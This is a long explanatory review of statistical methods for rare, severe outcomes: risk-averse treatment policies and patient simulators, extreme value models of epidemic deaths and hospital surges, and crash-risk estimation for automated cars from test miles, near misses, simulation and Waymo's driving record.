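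Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built a set of patient simulators from hospital records for comparing treatment policies. Their sepsis simulators have six measurements and three adjustable treatments. The objective is the expected reward, which is based on an organ failure score. *MedGym* reports safety separately, using blood lactate, so readers can see poor safety results even when the average reward is good.

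MedGym would still be a poor test of a policy designed to prevent rare harms. It adds normally distributed random variation to each patient's expected response. Real patients may occasionally react far more severely than a normal distribution allows, but simulated patients will not unless the expected response includes the extreme reaction. A CVaR calculated from these simulations would therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the variation is normal.

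### From simulations and records to patients

The same problem affects the other simulators. The original HIV simulator had no randomness, so a given policy always produced the same result and its CVaR equalled its average. Keramati and colleagues had to add random variation in the drugs' effectiveness to create any risk. They also added random errors and delays to the insulin doses. A policy that does well in these simulators is good at handling the risks the researchers chose, but a real patient may also miss doses, catch an infection or react to a drug in a way the programmers didn't anticipate.

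Hospital records contain real complications, but few patients received every treatment that a new policy would recommend. Suppose a policy agrees with doctors on 70% of decisions and a course of treatment has ten decisions. If agreement at each step is independent, the policy agrees with the doctors throughout for only 2.8% of patients. Out of 20,000 patients, that leaves about 565, and the 5% with the worst outcomes are about 28 people. Statistical models can use the other patients' records, but only by estimating how those patients would have fared under different treatment.

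Those estimates can be biased. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the patients who look sickest, and the records may not include everything the doctors saw. The drugs could then appear to cause deaths, and a model could recommend withholding them from the people who need them most.

A hospital could first run the algorithm without acting on its recommendations, and ask doctors to review those that differ most from the treatment patients actually received. This would catch some obviously dangerous advice. Measuring the effect on patients would require a randomised trial, and even a large trial would include few cases of the rarest harms, as the liver studies showed.

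### When protection costs too much

In the ten-patient example, treatment B reduces the worst outcome from 36 days to 11, but if the outcomes under each treatment are ranked and compared in order, the other nine are all worse. The average rises from 6.0 to 7.2 days. One way to balance the average against the worst outcomes is to minimise a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR. Treatment B becomes the better choice once the CVaR for the worst 20% has a weight of about 10%, so even someone mildly averse to severe outcomes might prefer it. Another way is to choose the treatment with the best average among those whose CVaR is below a stated limit.

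CVaR is a poor objective when treatment can't change the worst outcomes. In the intensive care records that Pias and colleagues used, 13.2% of patients died. If the only outcomes are survival and death, the worst 5% are all deaths, and they would still all be deaths if a treatment halved mortality to 6.6%. The CVaR for the worst 5% would therefore stay the same. For such patients, the average is a better objective unless the outcome is graded more finely than survival or death.

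The losses must also include the harm of doing too little. If an algorithm that sets doses of a blood thinner counts only bleeding as a loss, it can minimise the CVaR by giving no drug, and some patients will then have strokes.

Unlike worst-group training, which protects groups that an analyst names in advance, CVaR protects whoever turns out to do worst. But if doctors can identify those people before treatment, they don't need to give everyone the cautious option. Suppose a blood test could identify the patient who would be ill for 36 days under treatment A, and that this patient would be ill for 11 days under B. If that patient received B and the other nine received A, the mean would fall to 3.5 days and the CVaR for the worst 20% to 8.5 days, both lower than under either treatment alone.

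## Epidemic deaths and surges in hospital demand

Health authorities must also prepare for the worst outcomes, but for whole populations. They decide how many beds, staff, vaccines and masks to keep ready, knowing that what is enough for an average winter will be too little for a bad one. Ordinary winters are well documented, but pandemics have sparse records and death tolls ranging from thousands to more than 100 million, so researchers disagree about whether a meaningful average toll exists.

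### Bad winters and busy days in France

Thomas, Lemaitre and colleagues (2016), in *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health*, applied the block maxima method to two French series. The first was weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza between July 1979 and June 2011, adjusted for changes in the population's age. They summed the death rates over every run of eight weeks, about the length of a flu epidemic, and kept the highest total in each year from July to June. The largest of the 32 maxima, in 1999–2000, was 12 deaths per 100,000 people.

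The fitted generalised extreme value distribution has a location of 5.33, a scale of 1.97 and a shape ξ of 0.004, so its tail is almost exactly exponential. It gives a 3% chance each year of exceeding 12 deaths per 100,000 over eight weeks, or once in 30 years on average. The paper's abstract mislabels this eight-week total as an annual death rate. The 30-year estimate needs no extrapolation, since one year in 32 had already reached 12. The model is more useful for higher levels, where it gives yearly chances of 1.11% for 14 per 100,000, 0.19% for 18 and 0.01% for 24.

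Those last figures are much less certain than they look, because the 95% interval for the shape runs from −0.36 to 0.37. With the other parameters unchanged, a shape of 0.37 would raise the yearly chance of exceeding 24 from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 59. A shape of −0.36 would make any total above 10.8 impossible, although France had already recorded 12. The interval for the 30-year level, 8 to 16, also has an implausibly low lower end, since the fitted curve implies that totals exceed 8 every four or five years.

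The second series was the daily number of emergency visits at 37 hospitals in the Paris public network, from July 2004 to October 2014. Visits depend on the day of the week, so Thomas and colleagues compared each day with the same weekday a week earlier and kept the largest rise in each month. The 124 monthly maxima averaged 375 visits. The fitted model gives a 0.37% chance each month of a rise above 1,000, or about once in 22 years, and a 0.08% chance of a rise above 1,200. The largest observed rise, 1,133 visits, was far from the fitted curve. But the published parameters imply about a 15% chance that at least one of 124 months would exceed that figure, so the observation is only weak evidence against the model.

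Thomas and colleagues suggest that hospitals could base their reserves of beds and staff on a once-in-ten-years rise, which they estimate at 893 visits. A weekly rise is a poor basis for this. If daily visits rise by 300 each week for four weeks, the hospitals end up with 1,200 more patients a day, but the largest rise in the data is 300. A return to normal after a quiet holiday week also counts as a surge. Modelling the daily total or the number of occupied beds, with the seasonal pattern removed, would be closer to what a hospital needs to know.

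### What happened in 2020

By 30 April 2020, France had officially counted about 24,400 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals and care homes, nearly all from the previous eight weeks. In a population of 67 million, this is about 36 deaths per 100,000, three times the 30-year level. The comparison is rough because the count is not adjusted for age and COVID-19 has its own cause-of-death code, which the earlier series does not include. These differences are far too small to explain the gap.

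Under the fitted distribution, an eight-week total of 36 would occur about once in 3.6 million years. If the shape parameter were 0.37, the top of its interval, it would occur about once in 175 years. A planner using only the best estimate would have dismissed such a total as impossible, even though 32 winters of data were too few to rule it out.

Emergency visits are harder to compare. They fell sharply in France during the first lockdown, even as intensive care units filled up, so the surge did not appear in the visit counts that Thomas and colleagues had modelled. A count of visits also gives a patient with a sprained ankle the same weight as one who will need a ventilator for three weeks.

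Thomas and colleagues had warned that their method could not predict events of a different kind from those in the data, such as an H5N1 bird flu pandemic. Their model assumes stationarity, meaning that the distribution of values does not change over time. They checked that the mean and standard deviation stayed steady in moving windows and that correlations between successive values faded quickly. These checks are sensible, but they mostly reflect ordinary weeks, and no test on data from before 2011 could have detected a virus that appeared in 2019.

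Stationarity can also fail gradually, as the distribution of risk shifts over time. Schroeder, Lazarakis and colleagues (2023) found in *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* that influenza deaths remain more likely long after a pandemic's main waves, so risk in the years after 2020 may not have returned to the old distribution. One remedy is to let the risk depend on measured conditions. *Short-Term Effects of Extreme Heat, Cold, and Air Pollution Episodes*, a study of Luxembourg, examined the 10% of weeks with the highest excess mortality, when deaths were more than 18% above expected. Extreme heat roughly doubled the odds of such a week, and extreme cold multiplied them by 3.5 or 4.4, depending on the model. The share of deaths due to COVID-19 also predicted these weeks.

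A planner can use such a model to recalculate the risk for hotter summers. But this requires a forecast of the conditions, and each condition included in the model adds parameters. Thomas and colleagues decided against a version with a seasonal cycle because it would need at least two more parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 32 annual maxima.

### A pandemic in a short record

Including a pandemic in the data does not solve the problem if the record is short. *Using Extreme Value Theory Approaches to Forecast the Probability of Outbreak* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2015) uses 56 monthly counts of laboratory-confirmed influenza in Zhejiang province, China, starting in April 2009, at the start of the swine flu pandemic. The median month had 2.5 cases and the worst had 4,834. The paper fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the 18 months with more than nine cases and obtains a shape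 parameter of 1.30, which implies an infinite mean.

The paper estimates that a month with about 4,462 cases will occur once every five years. The whole record is shorter than five years, and its worst month came from a pandemic, so the estimate assumes that pandemics happen regularly. The published 95% interval is 1,087 to 7,251. The two-year and three-year levels have the same upper limit, which is exactly 1.5 times the largest observation, so it is probably the end of the software's search range rather than an estimate. The fit implies a 100-year month of about 230,000 confirmed cases, but this number has little meaning because, with 18 exceedances, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.5.

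### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The three largest, the Black Death (137.5 million), the Plague of Justinian (62.5 million) and the Spanish flu of 1918–1920 (58.5 million), account for almost three quarters of the deaths.

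To check whether the average means anything, Cirillo and Taleb used a maximum-to-sum plot. After each new epidemic, they divided the largest toll so far by the total of all tolls so far:

R_n = max(X₁, …, X_n)/(X₁ + … + X_n)

If the tolls are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, the largest toll's share of the total must shrink towards zero as the number of events grows. Among 72 draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would typically make up about 7% of the total. The Black Death makes up 39%, and the plotted share does not appear to approach zero. Cirillo and Taleb take this as a sign that the mean is infinite. Repeating the calculation with squared tolls tests whether the variance is finite.

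Taken literally, that is impossible, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the limit is so far above the data that a bounded tail and an unbounded one look alike. They therefore transform each toll Y before fitting the tail. With a lower limit L and the world population H, which they set at 7.7 billion, the new value is

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

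The transformation barely changes a death toll Y that is far below the world population H. The Black Death's toll, for example, rises from 137.5 to 138.7 million. A toll of half the world's population rises from 3.85 to 5.3 billion, and the transformed toll Z goes to infinity as Y approaches H. Because Z has no upper limit, it can have a generalised Pareto tail with a shape parameter above 1, which implies an infinite mean, without contradicting the limit on actual deaths.

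Cirillo and Taleb fitted this tail to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The shape was 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and the scale was 1.17 million. Reversing the transformation then gives a finite average for real death tolls above the threshold, which they call the shadow mean. Writing a for σ/(ξH) and using the threshold as L, it is

L + (H − L) × e^a × a^(1/ξ) × Γ(1 − 1/ξ, a)

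Here Γ(s, a) is the incomplete gamma function, the area under the curve t^(s−1)e^(−t) from a to infinity. The factor e^(−t) comes from the population limit and keeps the area finite.

The reported shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a mean of 13.9 million in the data. Using the shadow mean raises the average across all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

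These results appear to contain an error. The formula gives 20.1 million only if the scale is about 0.21 million, the value derived for the tail of all epidemics. With the scale fitted to large epidemics, 1.17 million, the formula gives about 57 million, and the overall average becomes about 20 million instead of 7 million. If this correction is right, the paper understates the risk from epidemics.

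The shadow mean is also very uncertain. Lowering the shape by one standard error, to 1.10, reduces the mean from 57 million to about 14 million, and raising the shape by the same amount, to 2.14, increases it to about 147 million. A 95% interval for the shape would extend down to about 0.6, well below the value at which the mean becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge in a footnote that more data might show that the mean is finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite because of the plots.

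### A log-normal alternative

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 tolls and disputed the evidence from those plots. He fitted a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the toll is normally distributed), cut off below 1,000 deaths. All of its moments are finite. The fit was good (p = 0.95) and, over the full range of tolls, significantly better than that of a power law. A power law did about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 350,000 deaths.

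Corral then simulated 72 tolls from his log-normal distribution and put them in the same rank order as the real ones, so that the largest came 11th, like the Black Death. The maximum-to-sum plot of the simulated tolls looked very much like the real one, although their true mean was finite. The ratio does eventually go to zero, but 72 epidemics are far too few to show it. The mean-excess plots were similar too. This is a convincing objection to the diagnostic plots, which can't distinguish an infinite mean from a finite one that takes thousands of events to estimate.

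Corral also found that the estimated exponent of the power law increases with the threshold, as it would for log-normal data. This argument is weaker, because the estimate would also increase for data from a generalised Pareto distribution with Cirillo and Taleb's parameters. Just above the threshold, that distribution's curve falls much more slowly than the pure power law it eventually approaches. For the same reason, rejecting a pure power law for tolls below 350,000 does not reject the generalised Pareto fit.

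A finite mean can also be a poor guide to epidemic deaths. Corral's parameters imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the data, and about 96% of epidemics would fall below it. More than half of that average comes from epidemics with death tolls larger than the world's population, because his distribution doesn't cap deaths at that number.

| Method | Average deaths per epidemic |
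|---|---|
| Average of the 72 recorded tolls | 4.9 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb, as published | 7 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb, with the scale for large epidemics | about 20 million |
| Corral's log-normal, no upper limit | about 25 million |
| Corral's log-normal, without tolls above the world population | about 11 million |

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make a related point in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a reply to critics other than Corral. They show a log-normal distribution in which 85% of observations lie below the mean and half lie below 13% of it. Corral's fitted distribution is far more spread out. The two sides disagree about the mathematical form of the tail, but on either view the average of 72 epidemics is a poor guide to the next one.

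### Deaths per head and per year

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured epidemics differently. They divided the number of deaths s by the world population S at the start of the epidemic and by its duration d in years:

intensity = s/(S × d)

Total deaths and intensity can rank epidemics in opposite orders. Cirillo and Taleb list 18.5 million deaths for the third plague pandemic, which lasted from 1855 to 1960. COVID-19 had killed about 3.5 million people after 72 weeks. But its intensity was 0.33 deaths per 1,000 people per year, compared with about 0.14 for the plague, whose deaths were spread over 105 years. Intensity is the better measure for hospitals, which can treat a million patients over a century more easily than over a winter. Total deaths are better for judging the whole loss, because a slow epidemic such as AIDS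 looks mild by intensity alone.

The Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu killed similar numbers of people, but the world's population was about 213 million during the first and 2.3 billion during the second. Scaled to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb's death tolls for the two become 2.2 billion and 194 million. Cirillo and Taleb say their conclusions also hold for the scaled tolls.

Marani and colleagues used 395 epidemics that began and ended between 1600 and 1945. They knew the duration and death toll of 182, and historical sources suggested that most of the others were small. To describe how diseases spread without vaccines or effective treatments, they left out later epidemics and any that such measures had ended. A generalised Pareto distribution with scale 0.0113 and shape 1.40 closely fitted intensities above 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people per year, over almost four orders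 of magnitude.

They kept this tail fixed but let the number of new epidemics vary, because it changed ninefold over the period. If F(i) is the chance that a single epidemic has an intensity of at most i, and n epidemics begin in a year, the chance that all of them stay at or below i is F(i)^n. Averaging this over 2000 to 2019 gives the present risk. Under the fitted tail, each epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of exceeding the Spanish flu's intensity of 5.7 per 1,000 per year. The published risk of this happening in a given year is about 0.11%, or once in 877 years, which implies about one new epidemic every three years.

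Marani and colleagues originally put this interval at 400 years. In March 2023, the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the revised article gives much lower risks.

| Estimate | Original, 2021 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish flu intensity, average interval | 400 years | 877 years |
| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 292 years |
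| COVID-19 intensity, average interval | 59 years | 129 years |
| Eight times COVID-19's intensity, average interval | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of the last in a 100-year lifetime | 38% | 17% |

The corrected article's summary box still gives the old 38% as the chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19. But both 38% and 17% refer to an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, a rough estimate of how intense it might have been without lockdowns and other measures. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was, the corrected interval of 129 years implies a lifetime chance of about 54%.

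The original 95% interval for the Spanish flu estimate, 332 to 489 years, was far below the corrected value of 877 years. Confidence intervals do not allow for mistakes in the calculation, but these intervals are also too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty from having a limited number of epidemics. Marani and colleagues obtained them by changing each recorded intensity at random by up to 50% and refitting the tail, which allows only for errors in the historical records. With 151 epidemics above the threshold, the shape parameter has a standard error of about 0.2. Changing the shape by one standard error while holding the scale fixed moves the estimate from 877 years to about 530 or 1,700, both outside the corrected interval of 730 to 1,081.

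The extrapolation becomes less credible the further it goes. In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic would kill most of humanity about once in 12,000 years or less. Such a pandemic would be roughly 100 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most extreme event in the data. Nothing in the record shows that the same power law continues that far. A virus that kills most of its hosts quickly may run out of people to infect, and survivors would change their behaviour long before then.

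### Old records and new medicine

The death tolls are often guesses. Cirillo and Taleb's sources give 25 to 100 million for the Plague of Justinian and 17 to 100 million for the Spanish flu. To test the effect of such errors, Cirillo and Taleb changed every toll at random by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data. The shape averaged 1.62 and stayed above 1 in every copy. It also stayed above 1 when they removed one to seven epidemics at random. But 20% is much less than the range in their table, and random changes tend to cancel out. If chroniclers exaggerated mainly the largest ancient plagues, the true tail would be lighter than any of the 10,000 estimates.

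Recent numbers can also be wrong. The table lists COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020, which is below the threshold for the tail fit. After 72 weeks of the pandemic, the count was about 27 times as high.

Small epidemics are more likely to be missing from the data than large ones. Only 12 of the 72 recorded epidemics began before 1500, although the years before then make up more than three quarters of the period. John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued that leaving out millions of small outbreaks amounts to selection bias. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory focuses on the largest events by design, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar tails. They are right that small outbreaks do not affect the shape of the distribution above a high threshold, but the number of small outbreaks does affect the chance that a new one will become large. Subsets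 of the recorded epidemics also provide no information about the unrecorded ones.

Conditions have also changed since many of these epidemics were recorded. The two deadliest in the list were outbreaks of plague, which antibiotics can now treat. Marani and colleagues' tail describes epidemics that no vaccine or effective treatment had ended, and they combine it with the number of epidemics since 2000. The result matches the present risk only if medicine would make no difference. Better monitoring can also make the estimate too high. If health authorities now notice small outbreaks that would have gone unrecorded in 1700, the count of epidemics rises, and the model gives each one the old chance of becoming severe. But people now travel much faster and live closer together, and more contact with wild animals may produce more new diseases. Historical data cannot show the net effect of these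 changes.

### Planning with an unstable average

Planners commonly calculate an expected loss by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected pandemic losses, does this by taking the area under the curve r(s), the yearly probability of a pandemic worse than s. That area is infinite for a generalised Pareto tail with a shape of 1 or more, so the expected loss depends on the largest pandemic the analyst includes. With Marani and colleagues' tail, raising that limit from the Spanish flu to the death of everyone on Earth within a year makes the average intensity of an epidemic five times as large. Four fifths of the expected loss then comes from the part of the curve beyond the Spanish flu, where there are no data.

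The chance of exceeding a particular level is easier to estimate, and a health service can compare that level with its capacity. Taleb and colleagues call such probabilities "essentially useless for risk management" because they don't measure how far a disaster goes beyond the level. That is a reasonable objection to using a single level, but a planner can calculate the probabilities for several levels and decide what to do at each. Taleb and colleagues prefer the average loss beyond a level, but nobody can estimate it reliably when the shape parameter is near 1.

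The shape of the tail also determines how much extra capacity reduces the risk. In Thomas and colleagues' model, preparing for 24 deaths per 100,000 instead of 12 reduces the yearly chance of being overwhelmed from 3% to 0.01%. In Marani and colleagues' model, doubling the intensity that a health system can handle reduces the chance by only about 40%. A somewhat larger stock of beds and vaccines is therefore very effective for ordinary winters. For pandemics, no affordable stock comes close to being enough for the most severe cases, and it is more useful to be able to expand quickly, for example by converting wards, retraining staff and starting vaccine production early.

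Taleb and colleagues go further, arguing that cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable, and that governments should act early to stop an epidemic's exponential growth by limiting large gatherings, quarantining travellers and using masks. Acting early makes sense on any of these estimates, because the measures cost little compared with a pandemic. But an infinite expected loss would justify unlimited spending on any measure that reduced the risk at all, so it can't help a government choose between measures. Even with a very uncertain tail, a government can ask how many deaths each measure would prevent in a moderate pandemic and in one like the Spanish flu, and favour the measures worth their cost in both.

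## Crash risk in automated driving

Road crashes kill far more people in an ordinary year than most epidemics do, but deaths are very rare per mile driven. A company can therefore test an automated car for years without learning how often it would kill someone. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of testing it would take to find out. American traffic at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

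The calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of patients. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, a car must drive n miles without a death, where

n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. The same calculation gives much shorter distances for more common events, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

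The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a car fails the test if a single death occurs. A car as safe as a human driver would pass only 5% of the time, and a car twice as safe only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered tests in which deaths occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2, and at the human rate 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of showing that a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before selling them. Researchers have tried to compensate for the shortage of test miles by extrapolating from near misses and simulating dangerous situations.

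### Extrapolating from near misses

The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and direction. For a car following another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. At junctions, where paths cross, analysts use a two-dimensional version. They treat each vehicle as a rectangle, measure the distance between the rectangles in the direction of their relative velocity, and divide it by the relative speed.

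Each encounter between two vehicles then gets a single number, the shortest time to collision during the encounter. Small values are dangerous and zero is a crash, so the analyst reverses the sign to turn the smallest values into the largest. A threshold u of −1.5 seconds, for example, selects every encounter in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses gives the chance that such a near miss becomes a crash:

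(1 + ξ|u|/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this chance by the yearly number of near misses gives the expected number of crashes per year.

The result is extremely sensitive to the shape parameter ξ, which is usually negative in these fits. Suppose the scale is 0.4 seconds and the threshold is −1.5 seconds (invented figures). With a shape of −0.2, one near miss in 1,024 becomes a crash. With a shape of −0.25, one in 65,536 does, and with −0.3 the tail ends before zero, so a crash is impossible. The standard error of the shape is about 0.08 with 100 near misses, which is too few to distinguish between these three values.

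Automated cars can record many near misses, because their sensors track the traffic around them. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate crash risk from moment to moment on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They fitted generalised extreme value distributions with a hierarchical model, which estimates risk in places with few near misses partly from data on the other places. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to whole road corridors and adds near misses with roadside structures. These models estimate how dangerous a stretch of road is, not how safely the automated car drives on it.

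### A comparison with police records

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared crash frequencies estimated from near misses with police records at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They used near misses between simulated human drivers so that planners could apply the method before building a road. One simulator followed fixed driving rules, and the other used a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They simulated one hour of morning rush-hour traffic at each junction and repeated the simulation five times.

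The simulator with fixed rules gave no useful predictions. At four junctions, its shape estimates were below −1, where the usual fitting method is unreliable, and at the fifth it predicted no crashes. The table gives the neural network's results for four of the five junctions, in crashes per year.

| Junction | Police records (95% interval) | Average of five separate fits | One fit to all five hours | Crashes inside the simulation |
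|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| D | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| E | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The averages of separate fits were inside the interval at all five junctions, and the single fits were inside it at three. This is an easy test to pass, because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been inside the interval at all five. The method did correctly identify junction D as the most dangerous.

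The two ways of fitting used the same simulated traffic, but their estimates for junction B differ by a factor of more than 100. The single fit's tail at B ends only 0.03 seconds beyond the point of collision, so a tiny change in the parameters would reduce the estimated probability of a crash to zero. At junction C the tail ends 0.23 seconds before that point, so the estimated probability is already zero, although the police recorded two crashes there.

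The published formula also appears to omit the number of near misses. It multiplies the chance that one near miss becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year, as if each period contained one near miss. At junction E, the published parameters put that chance at about 1 in 70,000. Multiplying it by the 1,752 five-hour periods in a year gives 0.025 crashes, close to the reported 0.04. If the five-hour observation period contained 100 near misses, the prediction should have been about 4 crashes a year, well above the police figure. The researchers also treated every hour of the year as a rush hour, which makes the estimates too high. The agreement with police records may therefore be partly a coincidence.

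At junction D, the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five hours (last column of the table), a rate of 47,304 crashes a year. The tail model fitted to the same cars' near misses predicted two to four. Liu and colleagues explain that the neural network was trained on hardly any crashes, so it never learned how people really crash. That is plausible, but it also means that the simulated crashes arose differently from the near misses, and that the tail model could not detect this.

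With real cars, too, near misses may have different causes from the worst crashes. In many near misses, a driver sees the danger and brakes late, while in many crashes the driver never sees it. An automated car may record thousands of near misses because its software accepts small gaps in heavy traffic, but its worst crash may happen because it fails to recognise a pedestrian. Recognition failures would also cause some near misses, but if those are only a small share of the sample, they will hardly affect the tail fitted to it.

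Time to collision also does not measure severity, because it reaches zero both when a car scrapes a bumper at walking pace and when it hits another car head-on at full speed. Estimating deaths would require a second measure, such as speed at impact, and a model of how the two vary together. Liu and colleagues had too few recorded crashes to test predictions for different levels of severity.

### Simulating dangerous situations more often

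In simulation, engineers can run the car's actual software and count its crashes instead of extrapolating from near misses. But ordinary simulation spends most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and gives each crash a smaller weight to correct for this. If situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulator, each crash in that situation counts as p(x)/q(x) crashes.

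Suppose that the car ahead brakes violently in one drive in 10,000, that the automated car crashes in 2% of those drives, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is two per million drives, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no crashes. An engineer could instead make the car ahead brake violently in half of the 10,000 simulations. About 100 of them would end in a crash, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is then

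100 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.000002

which is the correct rate, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million drives to be as precise.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning, because it saves effort only on dangers that the engineer, or an automatic search, has already found. Suppose the car has a second weakness, such as low sun, which causes a crash in one of every 100,000 drives without violent braking. The true rate is now about 12 per million. The 5,000 simulations without violent braking have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, so the engineer would usually still estimate two per million, and the small standard error would not reveal the mistake.

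O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used such a search in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated an automated car and five other vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of motorway in California, and trained the other drivers to imitate people in videos of real traffic. The search begins with normal traffic, simulates a batch of drives and selects the most dangerous 1%, judged by the shortest time to collision. It then changes the starting positions, speeds and driving styles to make similar drives more likely, and repeats these steps. In the resulting traffic, other vehicles boxed the automated car in and those behind it drove 20% faster.

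For a car that relied mainly on lidar (a laser sensor), the rarest event in the results was a time to collision of 0.14 seconds or less. The table gives the estimated number of such events per million drives.

| Method | Simulated drives | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

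Importance sampling reduced the standard error by over a third for the same number of drives. But the search had already used 500,000 drives, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Running all 600,000 drives as ordinary simulation would have given a standard error of about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. The method did better with a second car, which steered by camera, because the search took only 20,000 drives. At a limit of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 further drives gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for ordinary simulation.

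The paper reports estimates at eight limits for the two cars together. Importance sampling gave a lower figure than ordinary simulation at seven of them. At two limits the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The seven results are not independent, because the limits overlap, but an estimate that misses some kinds of danger would be too low in this way.

The events in this experiment were also much more common than deaths. Their rate, 12.4 per million drives of 2 kilometres, is about 1,000 per 100 million miles, roughly 900 times the death rate in human driving. Simulating fatal crashes directly would therefore be far harder. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses deep neural networks to guide the sampling, which may help when a simulation has hundreds of variables.

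A better search cannot find dangers that the simulator leaves out. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the model of traffic is accurate. Their experiment had no pedestrians, and every vehicle started at between 10 and 20 metres per second (22 to 45 miles per hour). A wrong-way driver at 80 miles per hour therefore had a probability of zero, which no weighting can correct. The neural network in the Leeds study had a similar gap, since its cars never drove faster than about 22 miles per hour, although crashes are much deadlier at high speeds.

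Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has instead simulated real fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method concentrates the test on situations that kill people, without having to guess their probability. However, it cannot reveal crashes that a human driver would easily have avoided but the software would not.

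### The record of a driverless service

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Most of those miles came after the company opened its service to the public, so they don't contradict the claim that nobody could collect such evidence beforehand.

The table compares the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

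| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Automated and human driving are hardest to compare on the most minor crashes, which provide the most data. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo must report even these to the federal road safety regulator, while human drivers fail to report most crashes that damage only property. The company considers it impossible at present to estimate reliably how often human drivers have such light collisions.

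Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison, and there are now enough of them to use. Waymo raised the figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benefit depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. These totals include crashes that other drivers caused, so better software in Waymo's cars can't prevent all of them.

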